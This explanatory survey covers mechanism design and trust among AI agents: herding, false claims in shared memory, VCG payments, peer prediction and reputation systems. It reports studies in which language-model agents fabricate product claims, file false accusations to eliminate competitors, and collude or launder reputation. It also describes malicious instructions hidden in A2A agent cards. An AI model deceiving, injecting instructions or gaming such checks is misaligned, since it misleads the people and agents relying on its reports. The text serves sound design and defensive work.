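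Agents that constantly tell each other what they believe, instead of posting each observation once, can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose A has evidence that makes it 70 percent sure of something, and B has no opinion. A tells B, who becomes 70 percent sure and says so. If A treats B's statement as new evidence, A's confidence rises to 84 percent. If A then tells B, and B makes the same mistake, B's confidence rises to 93 percent, even though there is still only one piece of evidence.

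Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied a similar loop in simulated searches. Four agents, simple programs rather than language models, looked for a target on a grid of 2,500 cells. Each could see only the 25 cells around it. In the version shown here, a search succeeded if at least three agents reached the target within 200 steps. A failed search counted as herding if the agents ended with nearly identical beliefs.

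| What agents share | Successful searches | Herding among failed searches | Messages per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | | 0 |
| Their best guess, at every step | 39% | 97% | 1,891 |
| Their five likeliest cells with probabilities, at every step | 63% | 99% | 1,622 |
| The same, but only after their uncertainty changes enough | 72% | 9% | 24 |

Sharing probabilities instead of a single guess led to more successful searches, but the messages were also five times as long. It didn't reduce herding, because a confident agent had more influence on the others, who then repeated its view back to it. An observer who checked only whether the agents agreed could have mistaken many of the failures for good coordination.

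The remedy in the last row makes an agent stay silent until it has learned something. It measures how spread out the agent's probabilities are (their entropy) and sends a message when this has changed by at least 0.20 since the last one. Finding the target changes it sharply, so the agent reports that at once. Successful searches took about 8 steps longer than with constant sharing, but more of them succeeded. (The paper's detailed results put the success rate nearer 70 percent than 72, which is still the highest of the four.)

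Farr and colleagues didn't test any agents that lie, and this remedy probably wouldn't stop one. An agent that falsely claimed to have found the target would appear very confident, and the other agents give more weight to confident senders.

### False entries in shared memory

Groups of language-model agents often keep a shared memory of what they have learned. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns that wrong or outdated entries can pass from one agent to another through this memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm such entries do in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents read sources about fictional events and proposed claims for a shared memory over six rounds. Another agent then answered a question using only that memory.

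When the memory contained one false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the reader repeated the claim 97 to 99 percent of the time with all four models tested, including Claude Opus 5. The reader had no other source, so this isn't simply gullibility. When the memory was empty, the reader always declined to answer.

Models differed more when the memory also contained the truth. Claude Opus 5 then mentioned the false value in 16 percent of its answers, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, mentioned it in 60 percent, sometimes alongside the true one. The truth helped less when there were more false entries. With three or more false entries beside one true entry, readers across the models gave the false value alone 42 percent of the time.

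Li and colleagues also tested whether agents make the problem worse by reading the memory and writing its contents back. When they stopped Claude agents from reading it, the agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries only fell from 28 to 27. Most of the repetition added apparent support to existing entries without creating new false ones. Repetition could still do harm if a group trusts a claim more when more agents repeat it, but this part of the experiment didn't test that.

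A group can try to keep false claims out of the memory by checking claims before adding them. The figures show the share of claims proposed by Claude Opus 5 agents that got past each rule.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% |
| A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| A language model approves it | 47% | 44% |
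| Two sources that don't look like copies support it | 25% | 11% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it and nothing contradicts it | 12% | 35% |

Only the last rule accepted a larger share of true claims than of false ones. The rule requiring two sources rejected most false claims, but it rejected an even larger share of true ones.

The last rule did well partly because the researchers had labelled the sources, and official ones were usually right. When a false claim came from a reworded copy labelled as an official document, readers repeated it in 70 percent of cases. Rewording also got false claims past the two-source rule, which recognised copies only by their similar wording.

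Li and colleagues then gave the two-source rule perfect information about which sources were copies. The rule rejected every copy, reworded or not, but still accepted 95 percent of false claims that two separate sources supported. Knowing where a claim came from can stop one source from counting twice, but two independent sources can still both be wrong.

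## Can payments make a true report the best one?

Free messages reveal only a limited amount about private facts, such as how urgent G's job is. Payments can make G's report more reliable if the amount G pays depends on what the others report.

### A price that the winner can't set

Suppose two early hours are available and three agents each want one. An hour is worth 9 points to A, 6 to B and 4 to G. The best plan gives the hours to A and B, for a total of 15 points. If the hours cost nothing and go to the agents that report the highest values, every agent has a reason to report a huge number, and the reports no longer show who values the hours most.

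If each winner paid its own bid, agents would no longer bid huge numbers, but they would bid less than the hour is worth to them. A would do best to bid just over 4, enough to beat G, but it would have to estimate G's bid. If A estimated too low and bid 3.5, G would get the hour.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed charging each winner the highest losing bid instead. If all three agents bid their true values, A and B each pay 4 and gain 5 and 2 points respectively, while G pays nothing. If G bids 7, it outbids B and pays B's bid of 6 for an hour it values at 4, so it loses 2 points.

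This works because each agent's price depends only on the other agents' bids. G wins if it bids more than 6, and it then pays 6 however high its bid was. A true bid wins the hour exactly when the hour is worth more to the agent than the price. Bidding higher can only add cases where the agent pays more than the hour is worth to it, and bidding lower can only make it miss the hour when the price is below that value. This holds even if the others lie, so agents don't have to predict each other's bids. Rules under which an agent does best by reporting truthfully are called incentive-compatible.

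### Paying for the loss to others

In the 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to other joint decisions. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, the group chooses the plan with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Without A, the hours would go to B and G, who would get 10 points between them. With A, they get 6, so A pays 4, the same as before.

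The rule also works when the same outcome applies to everyone. Suppose A, B and C must choose one hour for maintenance on the link. The values come from a worked example in *M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008), with hours replacing its abstract options.

| | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Value to B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Value to C | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 15 |

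Suppose the tie goes to 15:00. Without A, the group would choose 13:00, and B and C would get 11 points instead of 9, so A pays 2. Without B, the group would choose 14:00, and A and C would get 11 instead of 9, so B also pays 2. C pays nothing because the others would choose 15:00 anyway. C could exaggerate to make the group choose 13:00 and gain 3 points, but it would then pay 4.

What an agent keeps after paying is

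(its own value + the others' reported value under the chosen plan) − what the others would get without it

The agent can't change the last figure, so it does best when the sum of the first two is as large as possible. A true report makes the group choose the plan with the largest sum.

The VCG rule has few alternatives. Petcu and colleagues cite Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem that if agents may value the options in any way, essentially the only truthful rules are those that maximise the sum of their values, possibly with fixed weights. For example, a group that wanted to help whoever is worst off generally couldn't do so with a truthful rule.

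### Who works out the payments?

So far, something outside the group has compared the bids and collected the points. If the agents do this themselves, they have new ways to cheat. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, point out that bidders who run their own auction would each like to understate the others' bids. If A passes on G's bid of 4 as 1, A pays 1. Under the VCG rule, A also gains if the others never find a good plan without A, because A's presence then seems to do them no harm.

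In 2002 Joan Feigenbaum, Scott Shenker and colleagues studied this problem for internet routing, where each network carries other networks' traffic at a cost only it knows. In their method, the networks worked together to calculate the cheapest routes and the VCG payments, and no network could gain by misreporting its costs. But they didn't consider whether a network could gain by changing the calculation. *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) extended the method to cover that possibility.

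*Faithfulness in Internet Algorithms* (Shneidman, Parkes and Massoulié, 2004) calls a system faithful if each agent finds it best to report truthfully, pass on messages unchanged and calculate correctly. In the paper's informal description, the designer of a faithful system could give everyone the source code and invite them to change it, because no change would get them a better result.

Parkes and Shneidman suggest three ways to achieve this:

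- Keep each agent out of the calculation that determines its own payment.
- Ask agents only about their preferences. In an auction where the price rises step by step, an agent only has to say whether it still wants the hour, and it can't withdraw an earlier bid.
- Give each calculation to two agents. If their answers differ, a centre repeats the calculation and punishes whichever agent was wrong. If it punished both, one agent could threaten the other with a deliberate mistake.

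The last method needs a centre that can do the calculation itself. The centre should also check some matching answers, in case both agents sent the same wrong one.

A large enough subsidy would remove the need for these precautions. If a centre paid each agent the total value the others got, every agent would want the best plan for the group and would help to find it. For the two early hours, A would receive 6 points, B 9 and G 15, so the centre would spend 30 points to allocate hours worth 15.

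### Calculating A's payment without A

The system that Petcu and colleagues built, also called M-DPOP, keeps agents out of the calculation of their own payments. Its basic version works as follows:

1. The agents arrange themselves in a tree. Each sends its parent a table showing how much its branch would gain from each possible choice. The agent at the top picks the best choice, and the decision travels back down.
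2. For each agent in turn, the others solve the problem again without it and ignore any messages it sends.
3. Every other agent tells a bank how much it lost because that agent was there. The bank adds up these losses and charges the agent.

In the maintenance example, the others would have chosen 13:00 without A. B would have got 5 points at 13:00 but gets 6 at 15:00, so it reports a loss of −1. C would have got 6 but gets 3, so it reports a loss of 3. The bank charges A the total, 2 points. B and C each need only their own values and the two plans, and A has no part in the calculation. The bank is the only central authority, and it doesn't need the timetable.

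Solving the problem again for every agent takes time, so the full version reuses tables from branches that the missing agent couldn't have influenced. In tests on scheduling meetings, this avoided up to 87 percent of the extra computation. In other tests, it avoided almost 100 percent when the agents' decisions hardly affected each other and about 20 percent when they were closely connected.

M-DPOP's guarantee is weaker than that of Vickrey's auction, in which a true bid is best whatever the other bidders do. In M-DPOP, honesty is best only if the other agents follow the procedure, because they calculate the payment. Petcu and colleagues describe their system as fragile when agents are faulty or hostile.

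They also assume that agents are "rational but helpful", meaning that an agent follows the procedure unless it gains by departing from it. B gains nothing by telling the bank that A cost it 50 points, so under this assumption B won't do so. The assumption seems risky if the agents meet again tomorrow, because B would then have a reason to drain A's budget today.

### Where do the points go?

In the auction for the two early hours, A and B pay 8 of the 15 points the hours are worth. If those 8 points leave the group, it keeps only 7. In Petcu and colleagues' meeting-scheduling tests, payments took up to 35 percent of the total value.

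Sharing the points equally would give each agent 2.67, but G would have a reason to lie. If G bid 5.9 instead of 4, it would still lose, but the winners would pay 5.9 each and G's refund would rise to 3.93. An agent's refund therefore shouldn't depend on its own report.

Ruggiero Cavallo proposed such a refund in 2006. In a simple version, each agent gets back the total that would have been paid without it, divided by the number of agents. Suppose F also bids for an early hour, which is worth 3 points to it. A and B still pay 8 in total. If any one of A, B and G were absent, the payments would total 6, so each of those three gets back a quarter of that, or 1.5. Without F, the payments would total 8, so F gets 2. The refunds return 6.5 of the 8 points and give no agent a reason to lie. With only the original three agents there would be no refund, because removing any one would leave two agents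 for two hours, and neither would have to pay.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, in general, no payment rule can make truthful reports best for every agent, choose the best plan and return every point it collects. *BB-M-DPOP*, a follow-up to M-DPOP, returns some of the payments without giving agents a reason to lie, but it doesn't guarantee returning all of them.

### Agents that cheat together

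Truthful bidding is best for each agent alone, but a group of agents can gain by lying together. If G agrees to bid 0, A and B get their hours free and save 8 points in total. They can each give G 2 points in return, and all three gain. The timetable stays the same because the hours still go to A and B, but the bank loses its income.

Other deals lead to a worse plan. In the maintenance example, B and C could both claim that 13:00 is worth 50 points to them. The group would then choose 13:00 even without B, or without C, so neither pays anything. If only one of them had lied, that agent would have had to pay. After payments, B ends up with 5 points instead of 4, and C with 6 instead of 3. A gets 3 instead of 4, and the total value of the plan falls from 15 to 14.

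One agent can do something similar by using two names. Suppose F and G each have a job that needs both early hours, worth 14 points to F and 12 to G. F should win and pay 12. But if G registers twice and each name bids 14 for a single hour, G gets both hours. Neither name pays anything, because removing it would leave the total for everyone else, including G's other name, at 14 points. Petcu and colleagues assume that an outside system prevents false names, and they leave collusion to future work.

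### Voting without payments

Some groups have no currency that all agents value, so they can only ask what each agent prefers. Suppose A, B and C vote on the maintenance hour, with a three-way tie again going to 15:00. If each votes for its favourite, every hour gets one vote and 15:00 wins, which is the worst result for C. C can make 14:00, its second choice, win by voting for it instead.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that voting rules generally can't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose a rule picks one winner from three or more options, any option can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. Then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking, or one voter always gets its way.

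Payments avoid this result because the group knows that each agent would rather pay less. Other knowledge about preferences can help too. If the group knows that each agent has one favourite hour and likes other hours less the further they are from it, it can choose the median of the reported favourites. A false report then either leaves the result unchanged or moves it further from the agent's favourite. In the maintenance example, A and C have such preferences, but B doesn't, because it likes 15:00 best and 14:00 least.

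### Hiding work or inventing it

Agents can also lie about how much work they have. In the early 1990s Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein studied two agents that divide their tasks to save effort. An agent may hide a task from the other or invent one. The researchers called an invented task a phantom if the agent couldn't produce it on request and a decoy if it could.

Suppose A and B both need the results of job X, which takes 60 minutes, and job Y, which takes 30. Each would need 90 minutes to do both jobs alone. They can instead do one job each and share the results, but they need a rule to decide who does which. The figures show how many minutes A works on average under three rules. W is a 30-minute job that A invents and says only it can do when they split the work.

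| Rule | A is honest | A hides Y | A invents W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the jobs so that both save the same time | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| Split the jobs so that both work the same time | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| One agent does everything, chosen by a lottery that gives both the same average saving | 45 | 50 | 56 |

Under the first rule, honest agents toss a coin to decide who does the longer job. Suppose A falsely claims to need only X. By that claim, A would take 60 minutes working alone, while B would take 90. Each appears to save 30 minutes if A does Y and B does X, so they divide the jobs that way. A seems to do Y only for B's benefit, although A also needs the result.

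This lie fails under the second rule. A may have to do X while B does Y, and A then has to do Y again because it never asked for the result. But inventing W now succeeds. B does X while A does Y and pretends to do W, and both seem to work for an hour.

Neither lie helps A under the lottery. If A hides Y, it still has to do Y itself whenever the lottery picks B. If A invents W, it appears to gain more from the deal, so the lottery picks A more often. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved in 1993 that no lie helps an agent in such all-or-nothing deals if already having other tasks never makes an extra task take more work. The lottery does make the work slower here, because one agent takes 90 minutes to finish both jobs, while two working at once would take 60.

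### What counts as payment to a language model?

All these results assume that an agent prefers to keep its credits. A language model has no such preference unless something gives it one. It can be instructed to save credits, or trained with a reward for what is left after payments. It also has a reason to save them if they can buy something it needs for its task, such as computing time tomorrow. If they expire tonight, even an agent that is trying to do well has no reason to bid less than everything it has.

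The agent may also have a different goal from its owner. If G's instructions are to finish the job today, with no mention of cost, it may bid 7, win and pay 6 for an hour worth 4. The 2-point loss should discourage such a bid, but it falls on the owner. The owner may also not have told G what the hour is worth. G can then only guess, and no payment rule can turn its guess into a true report.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to incentives. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, for example, a small sharing bonus affected o3's behavior. But models don't reliably choose the option with the highest payoff, as the Qwen agents showed in the Stag Hunt. Neither experiment used a truthful payment rule, so we can't infer from them how models would bid under one.

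In 1987 John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people in sealed auctions with Vickrey's price tended to bid more than the item was worth to them, even though a true bid was their best one. They did much better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide when to stop. This format may also be safer for language models, because they don't have to work out why a true bid is best.

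Language models may also make it easier to cheat on the calculation. Shneidman and colleagues found several ways a selfish user could exploit BitTorrent, a file-sharing program that gives faster downloads to users who upload more. Most people still ran the standard program because changing it took effort. An agent that can write software could make such changes in minutes, so designers have less reason to expect agents to follow a procedure just because it is the default.

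### Truthful calculation with hostile agents

Filters that drop extreme values can't catch an agent that follows every step correctly but pursues a false goal. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) uses payments to counter this manipulation. Unlike Petcu and colleagues, Zhong and Angeli assume that agents may also want to harm each other.

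In their system, the agents search for the plan with the lowest total cost by exchanging partial information with their neighbours. They run this search once with everyone and once more for each agent, with that agent left out. A central unit takes the median of the plans that the agents propose in each search, asks the agents what each resulting plan would cost them, and calculates VCG-style payments. It also checks their answers against information from the searches. Zhong and Angeli report a proof that honesty becomes the best choice and the plan approaches the lowest-cost one, but only in the limit.

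The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each agent's cost must curve upwards as the plan moves away from that agent's ideal, which could describe shares of the link's capacity but not a choice between whole hours. An agent can replace its true costs with false ones, but it must do so in a fixed way and then follow the algorithm. The model therefore covers lying about goals, but not every departure from the algorithm that Parkes and Shneidman considered. The central unit also does more than the bank in M-DPOP, because it selects the plan as well as the payments.

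### Access as a reward

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies rewards that may suit AI agents better than money. A designer can decide which tools, data and computing power an agent may use, and make future access depend on what the agent reports and does now.

Tian builds on a model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) in which an agent can hide an ability but can't always fake one. Suppose an agent gains 3 points from hard jobs and 5 from easy ones, after subtracting its effort. An agent that can do both will pretend it can only do easy ones, so the designer has to offer at least 2 more points for revealing the ability, perhaps as access to better tools. An agent that can do only easy jobs needs no such reward, because it would fail a test of the harder ones.

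An honest report isn't enough in this model, because the agent still chooses what to do afterwards. G could truthfully say that its job is urgent, get the 14:00 hour, and then run something else. It could also lie about the job while already planning a different action. Tian shows that the rules have to make reporting honestly and then obeying better for the agent than any combination of a false report and a later action.

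This work is purely theoretical, and it assumes that an agent weighs immediate gain against the value of future access. That assumption may be reasonable for an agent that keeps working for the same owner for months. An agent that stops when its task ends has no future access of its own to lose, unless its instructions or training make it take into account what later agents will be allowed to do.

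## How can a report be checked when the receiver cannot see what the sender saw?

A payment rule can lead G to reveal what an hour is worth to it, because G both receives the hour and pays the price. It's harder to get an honest account of something only the sender saw. Suppose C has cleaned a dataset for A and reports that no errors remain. If that's false, A's job fails and C may lose nothing. A could check every row itself, but that would be about as much work as cleaning the dataset.

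A has four other options. It can ask C for evidence that settles the claim. It can find out the truth about a few reports and punish the false ones. It can compare C's report with one from another agent that examined the same data, which A can do without knowing the truth. Or it can use C's reputation, based on past checks, to judge a report that nobody has checked.

### Evidence that comes with the claim

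Evidence is most useful when it takes a lot of work to produce and little to check. B may have spent hours finding a timetable that fits all seven jobs, but anyone who receives it can verify it in seconds by adding up the load in each hour. A formal proof works similarly. Its author writes it in a language so strict that a small program can check every step, so the reader doesn't have to trust the author.

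A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. B's timetable may fit the job lengths that the agents reported, but if G understated its own, the link will still jam. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If C knows which rows A will test, it can clean only those, so A should choose the rows after C has finished.

When a sender can give evidence, the receiver can also learn from its silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in 1981 that if a sender could prove a favourable fact without giving anything up, a receiver should assume the worst when it doesn't. If G could forward a client's deadline and sends nothing, A can infer that there probably isn't one. This inference fails when A doesn't know whether the sender has any evidence, as when F kept quiet about the maintenance.

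G's client could also sign a message saying that it needs the results by 18:00. A would then have to trust the client instead of G, because the signature proves only that the message is the client's, not that the deadline is real.

### What a signed agent card proves

This limit matters for Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025 to let agents from different companies find each other and delegate work. Each agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The Agentic AI Foundation dates the first stable version, 1.0, to March 2026.

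*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how publishers sign their agents' cards so that readers can detect any change. This protects against "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where others send work. However, signing and checking are both optional, according to *Card Signing*, AG2's guide for developers who build agents with its framework.

As Ghumare notes, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. The signature also doesn't show that an agent can do what its card lists. A card lists skills as names, tags and examples, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". If E's signed card lists data cleaning, A knows at most that the holder of E's key made that claim. To test the claim, A could plant errors in a small dataset and count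 how many E finds.

A malicious publisher can hide instructions in the card's descriptions, which go into the context of the agent that reads them. A signature doesn't prevent this, because the publisher can sign a malicious card too.

### How often to check, and how much to take

If A can't check everything, it can check some reports at random. Suppose C saves 5 points of effort by skipping the cleaning and claiming that it's done. In general, let *g* be what a liar gains if nobody notices, *p* the chance that A catches the lie, and *L* what C loses if A does. A lie doesn't pay if

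*p* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *g*

With *g* = 5 and *p* = 0.1, the right side is 4.5, so *L* must be at least 45.

| Chance of catching the lie | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 15 |
| 10% | 45 |
| 1% | 495 |

The condition assumes that a liar loses its gain when A catches the lie. If the liar keeps the 5 points, the penalty must be 50 when *p* is 0.1. Here *p* is the chance that A catches a lie, not the share of reports A examines. If A examines one report in five with a test that detects half of all lies, *p* is 0.1.

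Checking rarely saves work but requires larger penalties, and A can't take more from C than C has. If C has left a deposit of 20 points, A must catch at least 20 percent of lies. Large penalties also make mistaken checks more harmful. An honest agent might accept a small average loss from these mistakes, but a single loss of 45 points could leave it unable to keep operating.

### Paying agents for matching reports

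In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method for cases where nobody can find out the truth. It scores a report by how well that report predicts another agent's report on the same thing.

The simplest version gives an agent 1 point when its report matches another agent's and takes away 1 point when it doesn't. Suppose the link is busy half the time, and B and C each look at it. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their honest reports match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Count the effort of looking as a loss of 0.1 points. If C looks and reports honestly, B earns an average of 0.68 − 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.26 points by doing the same, 0 by guessing, and −0.46 by looking but reporting the opposite. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues,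 2025) uses these numbers in an example about labelling pictures of cats and tigers.

This version fails when one answer is much more common. If the link is busy 90 percent of the time, an honest C says "busy" 74 percent of the time. B then matches C 74 percent of the time by always saying "busy", but only 68 percent of the time by reporting honestly.

Miller and his co-authors solved this by treating each agent's report as a forecast of what another agent will say. If B has seen a free link, there is a 62 percent chance that C will say "busy". If B has seen a busy one, the chance is 78 percent. B's "free" therefore counts as a 62 percent forecast that C will say "busy", and its "busy" counts as a 78 percent forecast. Because B gets a larger reward for a more accurate forecast, it does best by saying "free" when it has seen a free link, even though C will probably disagree. But whoever sets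 the rewards has to know how often the link is busy and how accurate the agents are.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a way to avoid this in 2013, by asking about several questions at once. Their rule pays 1 point if B and C agree about the same hour, and takes 1 if B's report on one hour agrees with C's report on a different hour. An agent then can't profit from giving the common answer every time. With a link that is busy half the time, the average payments, before any cost of looking, are:

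| What the agents do | Agree on the same hour | Agree across different hours | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "busy" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B reverses its reports, C is honest | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse their reports | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |

When the link is busy 90 percent of the time, honesty still beats always saying "busy", but it earns only about 0.06.

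The last row of the table shows a weakness that better payments can't remove. If both agents reverse their reports, the reports are related to each other in exactly the same way as honest ones. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that no peer-prediction rule can exclude this if it starts with no knowledge of the probabilities. However, consistent reversal is fairly easy to expose by comparing a few reports with the real state of the link.

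A more serious problem arises when agents have something easier to agree on than the truth. Suppose B and C both copy a broken dashboard that shows "busy" or "free" at random. Their reports always match for the same hour and match half the time for different hours, so each agent earns 0.5, almost three times what it would earn by looking. Two copies of one model could earn this kind of bonus without planning to, by making the same mistakes. In 2016 Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued that, for this reason, simple spot checks can work better alone than combined with peer prediction.

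Peer prediction also requires another agent with information about the same thing. It can help check reports about the load on the link or the quality of C's cleaning, but not about the urgency of G's job, which only G knows.

### Learning what to pay

An organiser that wants to pay as little as possible needs to know how accurate its agents are. In the cat-and-tiger example, if both agents are right 90 percent of the time, paying them 5/32 of a point for agreeing and taking away the same amount for disagreeing exactly covers the 0.1 points that looking costs. If they are right only 80 percent of the time, honest work earns about 0.06 points, which is less than looking costs, so they would do better not to look. A payment of 1 point keeps honest work worthwhile as long as accuracy is above about 66 percent, but the organiser pays more.

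Han and colleagues propose a method that learns the right payments in two phases. In the first phase, it obtains the true answers from an outside source, pays agents for being correct, and uses their reports to estimate how often they agree. In the second, it pays agents for matching reports without looking up the true answers, with a safety margin that shrinks as its estimates improve.

In a simulation with three agents and a million tasks, the opening phase took roughly 100,000 tasks. The method therefore still needs the true answers to many tasks at the start, although their share of the total falls in longer runs. Honesty paid best in all 1,000 simulated runs. But the researchers programmed the agents to be honest and calculated what lying would have earned, so the simulation tests the payments but not how agents respond to them. The theory also assumes that agents care only about their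 next payment, whereas an agent that planned ahead might distort its early reports to get better terms later.

### Peer prediction with language models

Two written answers rarely match word for word, even if both are right. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) therefore uses a small language model as a referee, which estimates how probable B's answer is before and after reading A's. A's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability, so if the probability doubles, the score is about 0.69. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say.

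Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the training never used the correct answers and the referee that scored the answers had only 135 million parameters. Training worked less well when a 7-billion-parameter model rated the answers directly.

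A better referee doesn't necessarily improve the method. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a referee of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. The larger model did better at rating answers directly, with a correlation of 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak referee relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions less accurate and gets a lower score.

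The scores are also noisy. Depending on the models involved, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44 to 81 percent of questions, so a single score is weak evidence about any one report. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics but negatively in general knowledge. When two or more of the four participants were deceptive, a referee with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive ones higher than the honest ones, though a smaller referee did better.

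### What a reputation can and can't predict

Once a group has some way of telling true reports from false ones, it can keep a record for each agent. A common estimate of the chance that an agent's next report is true is

(true reports + 1) / (true reports + false reports + 2)

An agent with eight true reports and two false ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. Adding the 1 and the 2 has the same effect as assuming that every agent has already made one true and one false report. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a single true report raises its score to 0.67 instead of 1.

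The estimate assumes that an agent will keep behaving as it has so far, and an agent that knows the formula can exploit this. After 98 true reports and no false ones, G's score is 0.99, and one lie lowers it only to 0.98. The formula also gives a lie that wastes the other agents' whole afternoon the same weight as a slightly wrong load figure. G can therefore build up trust with true reports about minor matters, then use that trust to get a damaging lie believed.

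The group can give more weight to reports on which more depends and gradually discount old ones. Neither measure deters an agent that is about to leave. Suppose the others' trust is worth 2 points a day to agent G, and a lie would gain it 5 points but permanently end that trust. G gains more by being honest if it expects to stay at least three more days, but more by lying if it is leaving tomorrow.

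Receivers can also miss more lies when they trust the sender. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings. Even when told to be honest, models competing for sales had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent. The platform couldn't inspect the products and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. The simulation also assumed that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely. A penalty proportional to complaints would therefore punish honest sellers for mistaken complaints and punish highly rated liars too little.

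The rule ignores complaints up to a rate of about 7.5 percent, roughly what honest sellers receive by mistake. Above that, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much per complaint as one with the lowest rating. The penalty alone did not reliably make the models more honest. They also needed a short written prompt, sent only when their rating had fallen, to reconsider what might have lost them sales. Explaining the rule in their instructions didn't produce the same self-correction. A reputation system may therefore fail to deter a language model that doesn't connect a loss with what it wrote earlier.

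### When agents file false complaints

Agents can also use a reporting system to harm each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), language-model agents competed at marketing, running chatbots or fishing, and could accuse each other of breaking the rules. Half of the agents misbehaved. In one version, the researchers had fine-tuned the misbehaving agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. In marketing and chatbots, those agents filed many false accusations, and some wrote in their reasoning that this would eliminate competitors.

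Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for handling an accusation across 12 combinations of task and type of misbehaving agent. A score of 1 means a rule removed agents no more accurately than chance.

| What happens after an accusation | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| The accused is out at once | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks it and removes the accused if it's true | 0.92 | 5.07 |
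| The same, but the accuser is out if it's false | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| The model checks only when the accusers' combined reputation is high enough | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, but each further false accusation costs more reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing accusers worked very well against agents with instructions to abuse the system, because those agents made so many false accusations. It also removed honest agents that had made a mistake or that the small model had wrongly contradicted. The last rule never had the highest peak, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, which is a good reason to choose it when a designer doesn't know what kind of liar to expect. Both reputation rules direct checks towards accusations from agents with a good record, so they often needed less checking.

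The two rules differ in how they treat agents that mix true and false accusations. The fourth rule uses a formula like the one above, except that newcomers start at 2/3. An agent with 80 true and 20 false accusations scores 0.80, so it can keep making false ones as long as it makes enough true ones. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. Under the last rule, the first false accusation counts as *k* false accusations, the second as 2*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, the same agent's score drops to 0.12.

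This escalation eventually penalizes honest agents too. An honest agent that is wrong 5 percent of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 accusations, but only 0.20 after 1,000. The simulations lasted 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A system that runs for months would have to let old mistakes expire.

### Robots that keep a shared ledger

A reputation is useful only if agents can't rewrite it. Some robot swarms store reputations on a blockchain, a ledger that every robot has a copy of and no robot can alter alone. Programs stored on the ledger, called smart contracts, apply the swarm's rules automatically. The ledger protects the record of what each robot reported, but recording a false report doesn't make it true.

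*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system by Volker Strobel and colleagues in which robots estimated what share of a floor was white. A robot had to deposit tokens to submit an estimate, and earned tokens if the estimate was within 10 percentage points of the swarm's average. Robots that kept reporting outliers ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

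Robots that know the threshold can evade this. Zakir and colleagues simulated some that always reported 9 points below the average, and these kept earning tokens while pulling the average down. The system also failed when half of the first robots were Byzantine, even though all the robots added later were honest. By the time the newcomers arrived, the average had dropped towards zero, so the true figure of 25 percent looked like an outlier. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes a related design in which robots gain reputation tokens for voting with the outcome and lose them for voting against it. This makes later votes safer if the majority was right, but gives the wrong side more power if it wasn't.

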